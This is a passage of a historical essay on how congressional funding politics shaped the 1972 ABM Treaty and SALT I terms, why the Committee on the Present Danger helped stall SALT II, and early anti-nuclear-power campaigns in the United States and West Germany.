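Neither Nixon nor Kissinger set out to limit American missile defences. Burr (2001), in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, describes a memorandum of May 1969 in which Kissinger told Nixon that a ban on ABMs was "probably not in our interest". Without American defences, more Soviet missiles would get through in retaliation for an American first strike, and Kissinger thought the number of deaths would probably affect a president's nerve in a crisis. The administration had changed its position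 by June 1972, when Kissinger defended the treaty to members of Congress with McNamara's argument about the arms race.

### The capital-only offer

The two delegations spent the first round explaining their views. The chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, said that an ABM race would be dangerous and that Moscow might even consider a ban. Nixon and Kissinger did not quite believe it. When Kissinger reported in January 1970 that the Soviets probably wanted a limited system against third countries, Nixon wrote beside it, "This is what they will insist on."

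In Vienna that April, the American delegation offered two options: each side could defend only its capital, or neither could have any missile defence. Neither option matched the system Nixon was asking Congress to fund, which would defend missile fields first and later the whole country. Baucom (1989), in *Origins of the Strategic Defense Initiative*, attributes the offer to a compromise inside the government. The State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted a complete ban, the Pentagon would not accept one, and the Soviet Union already had a system around Moscow. Burr thinks Nixon and Kissinger may have expected a refusal, which they could have used to ask Congress for more sites.

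Instead, the Soviets quickly accepted the capital-only version. Kissinger later called the offer a "first-class blunder". In 1971 he told Harold Brown, a member of the delegation, that he could not understand how it had happened, adding, "I often make mistakes but usually I know why afterward." The defences around Moscow could protect about 300 Soviet missiles based nearby, but the United States had no missiles near Washington. Congress was also unlikely to pay for a system that protected only Washington.

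The offer also created a political problem at home. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, warned Kissinger within days that if the Soviet reply leaked, it could have a "serious impact on the Safeguard debate in Congress". Senators were unlikely to fund a dozen sites once they knew that Moscow would accept a limit of one for each country. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee cut the money for preliminary work on the four sites that would have begun a nationwide defence. It approved only sites that protected missile fields.

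### Safeguard as a bargaining chip

By then the administration was defending Safeguard to Congress largely as something to trade. Baucom points out that this argument was awkward. To win votes, officials had to say they needed the system for bargaining, but if they said so too openly, the Soviets could wait for Congress to cancel it. Senators who had accepted in 1969 that Safeguard was vital to national security might also ask why Nixon was ready to give it up.

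Kissinger made the argument privately to congressional leaders on 23 July 1970, and two newspapers reported it the next morning. Before the Senate voted in August, the White House showed undecided senators a message from Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, on Safeguard's importance to the talks. The message apparently won over two of them. The amendment to stop Safeguard's expansion failed by five votes, so it would still have failed by one if both had supported it.

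In January 1971 two of Kissinger's staff told him that the four-site version of Safeguard would save only about 10 Minuteman missiles in the worst attack they expected by 1979. They thought it "highly unlikely" that Congress would pay for a nationwide defence, and saw a risk of losing Safeguard altogether. They still wanted to keep building it because of its value in the talks.

### The private channel to Moscow

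The Soviets proposed an ABM agreement without limits on offensive missiles, privately in June 1970 and formally in December. Many of Safeguard's American critics were willing to accept this. The Federation of American Scientists and the Democratic Policy Council supported it, and Senator Hubert Humphrey introduced a resolution calling for an ABM agreement first. In a March 1971 editorial, quoted in a note in the State Department's *Conversation Between President Nixon and the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, the *New York Times* objected to delaying an ABM agreement for the sake of "valueless limitations on offensive missiles".

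Nixon refused because Safeguard was the main thing he could trade for a halt to the Soviet build-up. Kissinger also worried about settling the ABM terms first. Once people knew a treaty existed, he wrote in his memoirs, the administration would be under "irresistible pressure to sign", and even if it held out, Congress would never again vote money for Safeguard.

From January 1971 Kissinger negotiated the link between the two subjects with Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, without telling the American delegation. When Semenov suggested a similar arrangement to Gerard Smith in May, Kissinger telephoned Dobrynin in a rage and said Nixon would "take this as a personal affront". Burr concludes from the transcript that Kissinger cared more about who got the credit than about solving the problem.

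On 20 May 1971 the two governments announced that they would negotiate an ABM agreement together with some limits on offensive weapons. Cameron attributes the hurry to Nixon's position in late 1970, when he had little to show on Vietnam or China and needed a visible result from his promise of peace. In a taped conversation transcribed by the University of Virginia Press, Nixon and Kissinger worried that critics led by the *New York Times* would ignore the link between offensive and defensive limits, and so tempt the Soviets to reopen it.

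### How the number of ABM sites fell

| Date | Proposed by | United States could defend | Soviet Union could defend | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 1970 | United States | Washington, or nothing | Moscow, or nothing | Soviets accept the capitals |
| March 1971 | United States | Four missile fields | Moscow | Soviets call it inequitable |
| July 1971 | United States | Washington or three missile fields | Moscow or three missile fields | Soviets refuse |
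| August 1971 | United States | Washington or two missile fields | Moscow or two missile fields | Soviets refuse |
| September 1971 | Soviet Union | Washington and one missile field | Moscow and one missile field | Americans refuse |
| March 1972 | United States | Two missile fields | Moscow and one missile field | Soviets object to the second American field |
| April 1972 | Members of both delegations | Washington and one missile field | Moscow and one missile field | Both governments accept |

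Nixon told his secretary of state in a letter that he wanted the four-to-one offer to bring the negotiating position "in line with our budget requests", because Safeguard's supporters in Congress might turn against the talks if an agreement threatened sites they had voted for. He knew his negotiators thought the Soviets would never accept the offer. The Soviet deputy minister who questioned the Americans about it was good-humoured but found it absurd. The offers of July and August looked equal, but the Soviets were not going to give up Moscow's defences, so in practice the Americans were asking for three sites to one and then two to one.

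Kissinger admitted to Brown in August 1971 that he had "no military rationale for the missile sites". He was holding out for them because the administration had asked Congress to fund them and because the sites put pressure on the Soviets.

Gerard Smith thought both sides would do better with no missile defences. Burr's earlier collection of documents shows Smith pressing this on Kissinger that summer, arguing that American missiles would then be certain to reach their targets in retaliation. The Soviets seemed interested, but the Joint Chiefs were opposed, and Nixon told Smith on 12 August to drop the idea. The State Department and outside critics supported a complete ban but could not overcome opposition from the White House and the military.

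The final formula originated on a one-day ski trip that the delegations took to Lapland in April 1972. On the flight back, Raymond Garthoff, the American delegation's executive secretary, suggested to two Soviet colleagues as his personal view that each side might defend its capital and one missile field. Eight days later Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, read a version of this to Kissinger in Moscow and presented it as a response to an American proposal. Kissinger was annoyed but accepted the terms, which were close to what the Soviets had offered in September.

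### Why SALT I did not limit MIRVs

Critics of the arms race were at least as worried about MIRVs, the separately aimed warheads that share a missile. The United States began testing them in August 1968, well ahead of the Soviet Union. A ban would have been easiest to verify before the tests were finished. Satellites can count silos but not the warheads inside a missile, so once a country has successfully tested MIRVs, its rivals have to assume that its missiles carry them.

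In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging both countries to suspend further deployment of strategic weapons, with MIRVs as a main concern. That month the American delegation proposed a ban on testing and deploying MIRVs, but required on-site inspection, which the Soviet Union had always refused. The Soviets proposed banning production and deployment but allowing tests. That would have let them catch up in technology while the ban held the Americans back, and satellites could not have verified compliance.

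The White House probably did not want its offer to succeed. The University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control* notes that Nixon and Kissinger had earlier rejected a complete ban. Kissinger had warned in 1969 that a ban would leave the United States with fewer warheads for retaliation. *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Paul Nitze, the Pentagon's representative at the talks, describes how he turned against a ban between late 1969 and March 1970. He thought the country had come to rely on MIRVs, and a Soviet counterpart had persuaded him that technicians could swap the warheads before inspectors arrived. But he had also told Nixon that the Soviets' bigger missiles would eventually be able to carry more warheads.

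The Senate's resolution was only advisory, and Nixon could satisfy it by making an offer that Moscow would refuse. Safeguard, however, needed Senate funding, which he came within one vote of losing. MIRVs needed funding too, but the Senate never came as close to stopping them. They also went into existing silos and submarines, so the Army did not have to announce new sites in the suburbs.

### The terms signed in 1972

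Nixon and Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The ABM Treaty had no end date, though either side could withdraw on six months' notice. Its first article, which the Soviets had proposed, banned a defence of the national territory. Each country could have one ABM site near its capital and another at a missile field at least 1,300 kilometres away. The treaty also banned ABMs based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. It limited radars because large ones take years to build, and a country that already had them could add interceptors quickly. Each side would verify compliance by its own national technical means, and both promised not to interfere with the other's.

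The Interim Agreement froze the number of offensive missile launchers for five years. The table combines figures from Baucom and Cameron.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ABM sites | 2 | 2 |
| Interceptors at each site | 100 | 100 |
| Launchers for land-based long-range missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Launchers on submarines | 656 | 740 |
| Launchers on submarines if older launchers were scrapped | 710 | 950 |
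| Modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |

The Soviet Union could therefore have 2,358 launchers and the United States 1,710. American officials justified the gap by pointing to the US lead in bombers, which the agreement did not limit, and in MIRVs. Part of the gap also resulted from an error. Early in 1971, Kissinger had casually agreed to Dobrynin's wish to leave submarine missiles out of the freeze. To bring them back in later, he accepted the 62 submarines that Moscow had originally wanted.

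A limit on launchers does not limit warheads. If the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles with one warhead each and replaced 500 of them with the new Minuteman III, which carries three, it would stay within the limit with 1,000 launchers but have 2,000 warheads. Replacing all of them would give it 3,000. The Soviet Union could also reach 3,000 by putting ten warheads on each of 300 larger missiles. The Nixon administration expected the United States to have around 3,200 MIRVs after the agreement expired in 1977.

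The ABM Treaty had removed the original reason for all these warheads, which was to overwhelm a large Soviet missile defence. The Soviet Union could now have at most 100 interceptors around Moscow, and 34 Minuteman IIIs would carry 102 warheads, more than the interceptors could stop even if every one hit. Both countries still kept adding warheads, to cover more targets and to keep up with each other.

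### Ratification

The Senate approved the ABM Treaty on 3 August 1972 by 88 votes to 2. The two opponents, James Buckley and James Allen, thought it immoral for a government to give up a means of protecting its people from nuclear attack. The Interim Agreement was not a treaty and needed only a majority in each house. It took longer because Senator Henry Jackson insisted on adding a demand for numbers equal to the Soviet Union's in any future agreement. The Senate then passed it, also by 88 to 2, and the House passed it by 306 to 4.

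When he presented the agreements to Congress, Nixon called the arms race "wasteful and dangerous", language he had borrowed from advocates of arms control. He also made concessions to win the support of people who disliked arms control. Laird insisted on new weapons that the agreements did not restrict, and the administration continued with the Trident submarine missile, the B-1 bomber and studies of a larger land-based missile. Kennedy had made a similar bargain with the Joint Chiefs over the test ban in 1963.

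The treaty allowed the United States a second ABM site, which the Joint Chiefs and the administration favoured building at Washington. They met "congressional and popular opposition" and quietly gave up, according to *Senate ratifies ABM Treaty*, an account by an Army historian (Lang, 2017). Congress provided no money. In 1974 Nixon and Brezhnev signed a protocol limiting each side to one site.

### What is known of Soviet motives

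Soviet leaders defended ABMs in 1967, but by 1970 they were seeking tight limits on them. Most of the evidence for why they changed their position is indirect, consisting largely of what Soviet diplomats chose to tell Americans and what American analysts inferred.

Semenov said in November 1969 that even a thin defence could grow into one that helped its owner strike first. In July 1971 he described the Minuteman sites as the "nucleus of an area defense system". Gerard Smith believed these fears were genuine. If so, Moscow took Safeguard more seriously than did the American officials who thought it protected nothing. That would explain why Safeguard kept some bargaining value despite its troubles in the Senate.

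The Soviets also had reason to doubt their own defences. The CIA reported in August 1970 that they had cut back their plans for the Moscow system, probably because they recognised that a determined attacker could saturate it or exhaust its interceptors. The Americans were ahead in both interceptors and MIRVs, so an unlimited competition would have been expensive and probably unfavourable for the Soviets. It is uncertain why they kept the Moscow system at all, but American officials guessed that it was meant to stop a small Chinese attack or protect the high command.

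Soviet leaders also wanted the United States to recognise nuclear parity. When the Presidium of the Supreme Soviet discussed the agreements in September 1972, members noted with satisfaction that it had done so. The defence minister, Andrei Grechko, assured them that research on missile defence could continue. None of these motives depended on protest in the Soviet Union. American protest could have affected Soviet calculations by giving Moscow a reason to wait for Congress to cancel Safeguard. Nitze complained that the Soviets followed American politics closely and stalled accordingly. In the end, however, they did not wait, agreeing in 1971 to link the two subjects and in 1972 to include submarines.

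### Congress and the low limits on ABMs

American records on missile defence from 1970 to 1972 refer repeatedly to Congress. Laird feared the effect of a leak on the Safeguard vote, Kissinger's staff expected Congress to refuse a nationwide system, and Nixon tailored an offer to the budget. One of the administration's arguments for the agreement in *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972) was, "We could not get full Safeguard through Congress under any circumstances." Nixon was blunter in private. In the State Department's *Conversation Between President Nixon and his Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, he dismissed Jackson's objections to the treaty by saying, "We couldn't get any more ABM sites if it were flying."

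The statements from 1972 are somewhat suspect, because by then Nixon was defending the treaty against conservatives and it suited him to blame Congress. Those from 1970 and early 1971 are better evidence, because the people making them were still trying to get more sites. The best evidence is that Congress later refused to pay for the second site the treaty allowed. If the treaty had been a tighter limit than opposition in the Senate, the administration would have built that site as soon as it could.

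A reluctant Congress was still not enough to produce a treaty, because it could stop American sites but could not make the Soviets limit theirs. The Soviets accepted limits because they preferred low numbers. That preference would have made a large American system hard to negotiate even with generous funding, as the reception of the four-to-one offer shows. With a willing Congress, Nixon would probably have kept building Safeguard while holding out for more sites or deeper cuts in Soviet missiles. There might have been no treaty in 1972, or one with a higher ceiling.

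The other common explanations account for different parts of the outcome. Parity helps explain why both countries were ready to talk, but two equal powers could as easily have agreed on large defences as on small ones. Cost and technical weakness bear directly on the low limits, but they were also among the main reasons senators gave for opposing Safeguard, so they partly explain Congress's reluctance and are not an alternative to it. Détente and the election calendar best explain the date. *America's Cold Warrior* describes Nixon and Kissinger as caring more about having an agreement before the 1972 campaign than about what was in it. Nixon thought he could not avoid what he called the "peace issue", and Kissinger told him that the treaty would bring "very widespread acclaim".

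It is harder to say how much of the Senate's resistance came from the movement against missile defence. Nitze, who lobbied for Safeguard, agreed with Cameron's later view that the opposition grew mainly out of disenchantment with the Vietnam War. The war explains why so many senators were willing to oppose a weapon in 1969, but not why they opposed Safeguard rather than MIRVs, which were arguably more dangerous. The suburban protests and the scientists' testimony help explain that choice, so protesters can claim some indirect credit for the low ABM limits, through their effect on funding votes rather than through any demand for a treaty.

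The case for crediting opponents of ABM with the limits on offensive missiles is much weaker. Congress's reluctance to fund new missiles probably made Nixon readier to accept a freeze that allowed the Soviets more launchers, as Cameron argues. But many of the politicians, scientists and editors who criticised Safeguard were willing to accept an ABM agreement first and leave offensive missiles for later. If Nixon had done what they asked in the winter of 1971, there might have been no limits on launchers in 1972.

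## SALT II and the campaign against it, 1972 to 1980

Most of the public campaigns that troubled American presidents in the 1960s called for fewer nuclear tests or weapons, but the best-organised campaign of the late 1970s opposed an arms control treaty, SALT II. Its leaders believed that agreements with Moscow were weakening the United States. SALT II was meant to replace the five-year freeze on missile launchers that Nixon had signed in 1972, but the Senate never voted on the new treaty.

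### Jackson's demand for equal numbers

Senator Henry Jackson objected that the 1972 freeze allowed the Soviet Union more launchers than the United States, so he attached an amendment to the resolution approving the freeze. It asked the president to seek a future treaty that "would not limit the United States to levels of intercontinental strategic forces inferior" to Soviet ones. The Senate adopted the amendment by 56 votes to 35 on 14 September 1972, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 824*. The amendment was only a request, but it showed negotiators what the next treaty would need to win two thirds of the Senate.

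Jackson never settled what had to be equal. *The Jackson Amendment* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009), by the analyst Michael Krepon, collects Jackson's explanations from that summer. On 3 August Jackson wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to have equal numbers of land-based and submarine missiles. A week later he wanted equal launchers adjusted for throw-weight, the weight of warheads and equipment a missile can carry. By September he was counting bombers too. Krepon thinks the vagueness helped Jackson, since few senators could vote against equality and he could later decide whether a treaty had achieved it.

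The American and Soviet forces were so different that they could not be equal by every measure. Soviet missiles were bigger, and Nixon's officials had justified accepting fewer launchers by pointing to the American lead in warheads and bombers. Jackson replied that "technology cannot substitute for numbers" (reprinted in the Congressional Record, 1972).

### From Vladivostok to Vienna

Talks on SALT II began in November 1972. Two years later, in Vladivostok, President Gerald Ford and Leonid Brezhnev agreed to limit each country to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, including no more than 1,320 with MIRVs. A government paper held by the Reagan Library notes that this met Congress's demand for equal totals, so Jackson had probably influenced the terms. But they did not limit throw-weight. Negotiators then got stuck on American cruise missiles, which are small pilotless jets, and on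 whether the Backfire, a new Soviet bomber, should count as a long-range weapon. EBSCO's *SALT II Is Signed* recounts that Ford backed away from the talks before the 1976 election.

President Jimmy Carter wanted much deeper cuts. In March 1977 his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, took two proposals to Moscow. The first would have set limits well below the Vladivostok ceilings and restricted the heaviest Soviet missiles. The second would have kept the ceilings and postponed the argument over cruise missiles and the Backfire bomber. The Soviets rejected both.

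Platt (1982), in *The Politics of Arms Control and the Strategic Balance*, reports that the administration put several of Jackson's recommendations into the larger proposal, partly to win his vote. The administration lost time and did not get his vote, and critics could compare every later draft with the cuts Carter had first requested.

Carter and Brezhnev signed the treaty in Vienna on 18 June 1979. The table lists its main limits, taken from the official account reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists.

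| Weapons counted | Limit for each country |
|---|---|
| Long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400, falling to 2,250 at the end of 1981 |
| Launchers of MIRVed missiles, plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 |
| Launchers of MIRVed missiles | 1,200 |
| Launchers of land-based MIRVed missiles | 820 |
| New types of land-based missile | One, with up to ten warheads |

The treaty was to last until the end of 1985. A protocol restricted mobile missiles and some cruise missiles until the end of 1981, and a joint statement set out aims for SALT III.

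Because satellites cannot see inside a missile, the negotiators had also agreed that once a country had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type would count as having them. Both countries promised not to encrypt telemetry, the data that a missile transmits during a test, when doing so would hinder verification.

### Nitze's argument about the silos

Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate SALT I, resigned from the American delegation in 1974. In January 1976 he argued against the direction of the talks in an article in *Foreign Affairs*. *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, follows the argument through the next four years.

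If every missile carries one warhead and some warheads miss, an attacker uses up more missiles than it destroys, so striking first gains nothing. MIRVs reverse this, because one missile can destroy several. The Soviet SS-18 could carry ten warheads and weighed over 200 tons, compared with about 36 tons for the American Minuteman III. SALT II would let the Soviet Union keep about 300 missiles the size of the SS-18, which could deliver 3,000 warheads against roughly 1,000 Minuteman silos. Nitze predicted in December 1978 that by the 1980s the Soviets might be able to destroy 90 per cent of America's land-based missiles with a third of their own MIRVed ones.

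The president would still have submarines and bombers. But if he used them against Soviet cities, the Soviets could destroy American cities with the missiles they had left, so he might surrender instead. Nitze thought such a war very unlikely. He worried mainly that Soviet leaders would become bolder in places like the Middle East if they were confident that an American president would have to back down in a crisis.

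Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, told the president that casualty estimates were too uncertain to support this kind of reasoning. McGeorge Bundy, formerly Kennedy's national security adviser, thought Nitze's scenarios "highly implausible" but conceded that the threat to the silos was "unpleasantly real". The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1980 that having more missiles left over would help only if both countries kept sparing each other's cities. Soviet leaders would have had to risk their country on the United States holding back after hundreds of nuclear explosions on American soil.

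Even someone who accepted Nitze's premise could support the treaty, which limited each Soviet SS-18 to ten warheads. When Vance pointed this out in June 1979, Nitze answered that the Soviets probably would not exceed that number before 1985 anyway. But his own remedy, shuffling American missiles among many shelters, would work better with a limit on Soviet warheads, because without one Moscow could add warheads to match the shelters. Nitze's political objection was harder to answer. He expected Congress to treat the signing as the end of the arms race and refuse money for new missiles.

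### The Committee on the Present Danger

Nitze made this case largely through the Committee on the Present Danger, founded in 1976 by former government officials from both parties, academics, businessmen and trade unionists. Ronald Reagan was a member. In its founding statement, quoted in the Journal of Civil Defense (1978), the committee warned that Americans could find themselves "isolated in a hostile world" and facing "bitter choices between war and acquiescence". Its director, Charles Tyroler, had previously run a committee supporting the Vietnam War, according to the Hoover Institution's *Committee on the Present Danger records, 1976-1992*.

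The committee campaigned through publications, polls and public debates rather than mass marches. The Hoover Institution's *Register of the Committee on the Present Danger records* describes its pamphlets as perhaps its most important activity. When the government issued a booklet defending SALT, the committee published a rebuttal. It also commissioned its own polls, and in the *Washington Post* Nitze and a colleague disputed polls conducted by others. Its analysts debated officials in public. Vassar's *September 25, 1979* (1979) describes one such debate in the college chapel, organised by the local League of Women Voters.

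Nitze also had access that few protesters had. He kept his security clearances and served on "Team B", a group of outside experts whom the CIA allowed to reinterpret its intelligence on the Soviet Union. The group's alarming report leaked soon after Carter's election. In August 1977 Carter met Nitze and other committee members at the White House. He complained in his diary that they had insinuated the country was "on the verge of catastrophe".

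The committee's first major fight was over Paul Warnke, whom Carter chose as chief negotiator in early 1977. Warnke had argued that the United States could slow the arms race by showing restraint. Nitze, once his friend and superior, testified bitterly against him and seemed to call himself the better American. The Senate confirmed Warnke by 58 votes to 40, but Platt points out that the 40 votes against him were six more than opponents would need to defeat a treaty.

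### The treaty's lukewarm supporters

Carter's officials decided in the winter of 1977–78 to present SALT II as a modest improvement and a step towards SALT III. They also kept senior Pentagon officials from campaigning for it before the signing, for fear of upsetting the negotiations. Their opponents therefore had two years to define the treaty. The administration began campaigning in earnest only in the spring of 1979, when Brown and the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, gave the speeches reported in Time's *Starting the campaign for a new U.S.-Soviet arms pact*. Officials then toured the country explaining the details to local leaders. Graham finds that only about 6 per cent of the public could name an advantage of the treaty related to its purpose. The treaty would have required the Soviet Union to destroy several hundred missiles and the United States none, but officials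 gave little emphasis to this fact, which might have impressed voters.

People who wanted disarmament had little reason to campaign for SALT II. The treaty left each country with 2,250 launchers and bombers and room to add many warheads. Carter was also trying to win over sceptics by building the MX, a large new missile that the treaty allowed. The Federation of American Scientists called the MX decision "a price of ratification" in *FAS Terms MX the ABM of the 1980's* (1979). The group promised to fight the missile, which it expected to cost more than $30 billion, and demanded better results from SALT III.

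Several liberal senators also had doubts, including George McGovern, Mark Hatfield and William Proxmire. McGovern put his effort into the next treaty. The Federation of American Scientists' *SALT III Emerging Out of SALT II* (1979) reports that on 1 November he won the Foreign Relations Committee's unanimous support for a declaration seeking deeper cuts. Vance had also called SALT II a "cornerstone" for further limits, in a speech quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

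In 1963, after years of protest against fallout, Kennedy could rely on Norman Cousins and a citizens' committee. Carter had no comparable movement to call on. The disarmament groups were small, and the activists most worried about nuclear technology mostly opposed power stations. Many Americans who ignored SALT II would support a nuclear freeze a few years later.

### What the polls showed

Harris polls from 1977 to 1979 found that between 67 and 80 per cent of Americans favoured an agreement with the Soviet Union to limit nuclear arms. Yet in 1977 a third of Americans had never heard of SALT, and in January 1979 a substantial majority could not say which countries were taking part in the negotiations. Support for the treaty itself fell, as these figures from Platt show.

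| Survey | Date | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News and Associated Press | April 1979 | 72% | 19% |
| NBC News and Associated Press | July 1979 | 50% | 40% |
| NBC News and Associated Press | September 1979 | 43% | 50% |
| Gallup, informed respondents | March 1979 | 27% | 9% |
| Gallup, informed respondents | March 1980 | 26% | 26% |

Gallup's figures are low because it apparently left out people who did not know about SALT II. Among the rest, support barely changed while opposition almost tripled. As more people heard about the treaty, nearly all the net gain went to its opponents.

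Graham puts support for SALT II at no more than about 40 per cent, even at the start, while support for arms control in general stayed near 70 per cent. The high NBC figure for April may reflect that general support, since the two governments had not yet finished the treaty. Carter's pollster, Patrick Caddell, wrongly took approval of arms control as a sign that people would back SALT II. State Department specialists warned against this reading, but the officials managing the treaty ignored them.

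Midge Decter, a member of the Committee on the Present Danger, later told The New York Sun that the committee had been created to defeat SALT II and had succeeded (*Committee on Present Danger Is Being Revived*). The polls support a smaller claim. Graham finds that Americans were already becoming more hawkish before the committee existed, and that the trend did not speed up afterwards. He thinks the committee reduced public support for the treaty by ten percentage points at most. It succeeded mainly by shifting the debate from the treaty to Soviet strength, on which much of the public already agreed with it.

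### Why the Senate never voted

On 3 January 1980, days after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to delay its debate on SALT II. The treaty had already run into trouble in 1979, after the United States lost listening posts in the Iranian revolution that it had used to follow Soviet missile tests. The loss made it harder to argue that the United States could verify Soviet compliance. Senator John Glenn cared more about verification than about anything else in the treaty. In November 1977 he had asked for a simple table showing how well the government could check each limit, and he had waited about seven months for it. He eventually opposed the treaty.

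At the end of August 1979, Frank Church, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, announced that a Soviet combat brigade was in Cuba. Church, who faced a difficult re-election, said the Senate would not approve SALT II while the troops remained. Officials later concluded that Soviet troops had been there since the 1960s. The news still delayed the treaty for weeks, which suggests that its support was already weak. In November, Iranian militants took American diplomats hostage in Tehran. The crisis reinforced the Committee on the Present Danger's message that the United States was in retreat, although it had no bearing on missiles.

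The best evidence on the treaty's chances comes from two committee votes before the invasion of Afghanistan. Church's committee approved it in November by nine votes to six, short of the two-thirds majority it would need in the full Senate. In December the Armed Services Committee adopted a hostile report by ten votes to none, with seven abstentions. *The case for proceeding directly to SALT III*, an opponent's article in The Christian Science Monitor, concluded that the treaty had lacked the votes even before the invasion. The opponent had an interest in saying so, but the committee votes make his claim plausible.

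Brzezinski thought the Senate would probably have approved the treaty if the negotiators had finished eight to twelve months earlier. Platt agrees that the delay hurt the treaty's chances and blames Carter's political mistakes for much of it. Carter had lost time in 1977 partly because he was trying to satisfy Jackson, so the domestic campaign helped leave the treaty exposed to the foreign crises of 1979.

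Carter gave up on SALT II in January 1980 because the Soviets had invaded Afghanistan, but an invasion did not have to end the treaty's chances. The superpowers had opened SALT only fifteen months after Soviet troops entered Czechoslovakia in 1968. In 1980 the treaty had too few committed supporters to revive it, and that November voters elected Reagan, who wanted to scrap it. The organised opposition would probably have made ratification difficult even if the Soviets had stayed out of Afghanistan. Without that opposition, SALT II would have had a fair chance of passing before the invasion.

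### Limits without ratification

The opponents prevented ratification but did not immediately end the limits. Carter said in 1980 that the United States would comply as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar promise. Reagan continued the policy in 1982. He accused Moscow of violations in 1984 and 1985, but both countries largely stayed within the main ceilings. In May 1986, five months after the treaty would have expired if the Senate had approved it, Reagan announced that it would no longer govern American decisions about nuclear forces.

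## The movement against nuclear power in the 1970s

While SALT II was losing support in the Senate, campaigns against nuclear power stations were drawing some of the largest crowds of the decade. Most campaigns aimed to stop a particular plant, and their opponents were electricity companies, licensing boards and regional governments. The campaigns often delayed construction and sometimes prevented it. In the United States, though, utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the biggest protests began.

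### From fallout to reactors

Many people who feared the bomb in the early 1960s had high hopes for reactors. In their first manifesto, in 1962, Students for a Democratic Society looked forward to smaller and more humane cities running on nuclear energy. The historian Mario del Pero finds in *‘We Are All Harrisburg’* (2015) that the earliest opponents of nuclear power stations mostly wanted to protect scenery. But at Bodega Bay, a harbour north of San Francisco where residents stopped a planned reactor, campaigners also used arguments about fallout. In 1963 they released 1,500 balloons and, on the labels, asked finders to imagine each one as strontium-90 or radioactive iodine.

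Reactor critics also drew some of their experts from fallout research. In 1963 the AEC put the physician and chemist John Gofman in charge of studying radiation and health at its Livermore weapons laboratory. Six years later Gofman and a colleague, Arthur Tamplin, attacked the AEC's limit on public exposure, an average of 170 millirem a year. They calculated that if every American received that dose, there would be about 17,000 extra cases of cancer a year, and they later raised that figure. The AEC replied that power stations released only a tiny fraction of what the limit allowed. Both claims could be true, because Gofman and Tamplin were describing what the rules permitted. But the AEC had little reason to keep the limit if plants could easily stay so far below it. In 1971 it proposed that plants be designed to expose their neighbours to no more than about 5 millirem a year.

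A dispute over emergency cooling did more harm to the AEC's reputation. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the fission products in it are still decaying. If a pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to flood the core before the fuel melts. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, steam drove most of the emergency water back out through the break. The AEC opened hearings in January 1972 that ran for well over a year. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group from Cambridge, Massachusetts, cross-examined the AEC's own engineers and revealed doubts the agency had kept quiet. The final rules were only slightly stricter than the interim ones. They lowered the maximum fuel temperature allowed in such an accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit.

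A 1954 law had made the AEC responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power, and the cooling hearings made that conflict of interest hard to defend. In 1974 Congress split the agency and gave licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Del Pero also connects the loss of trust to a wider disillusionment with experts after the 1960s. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* credits the protesters with starting whatever safety culture the American industry had, because they had to learn each plant's faults to oppose it credibly. The cooling hearings partly support this, although many of the doubts came from inside the AEC.

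### Courts, licences and California's 1976 law

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 gave opponents a new way to challenge nuclear plants in court. It required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of what they approved, such as the much warmer water that power stations return to rivers after using it for cooling. In July 1971, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC's narrow reading of its duties made "a mockery of the Act". The agency had to redo its reviews of plants around the country. It issued four construction permits that year, compared with ten in 1970, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*.

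Opponents could also join licensing hearings, question witnesses and appeal. They delayed projects this way more often than they won their cases. In *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt wrote that he knew of no case in the United States or West Germany in which an appeals court had permanently revoked a reactor's licence.

Federal law limited what American states could do, because it reserved radiation safety for the Atomic Energy Commission. When Minnesota set much stricter limits of its own, the courts struck them down. In 1976 California got around this restriction with a law that barred new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of their waste permanently. The legislature hurried the law through just before the June vote on Proposition 15, a harsher measure that campaigners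 had put on the ballot and that would have severely restricted nuclear power. Voters rejected Proposition 15 by about two to one, and six other states rejected similar measures that November, but California's law remained. In 1983 the US Supreme Court upheld it as an economic measure, since a plant with nowhere to send its waste might have to close.

The campaigners lost the vote but still got a moratorium. In 1978, San Diego's electricity company abandoned a planned reactor in the desert after failing to get an exemption from the moratorium. In conservative Kern County, 70 per cent of voters rejected another plant, which would have competed with farmers for water.

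### Wyhl, Brokdorf, Malville and Seabrook

In February 1975 a few hundred people occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, a West German village in wine country near the French border. Police removed them within days, but several thousand returned and held the site for most of the year. A court in Freiburg suspended construction that March because it doubted that a pause would cause an electricity shortage (Kolb, *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*). The state government, the contractor and the protesters then agreed on a moratorium, and the utility never built the reactor.

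Protesters tried to repeat this at Brokdorf, on the Elbe near Hamburg, but the authorities had fortified the site. About 30,000 people demonstrated there in November 1976, and some fought the police. In 1977 courts halted work at Brokdorf and three other plants. The Brokdorf judges asked how they were supposed to determine the public interest when politicians had not agreed on it. Work resumed in 1981, when as many as 100,000 people marched against it despite a ban. The reactor started up in 1986.

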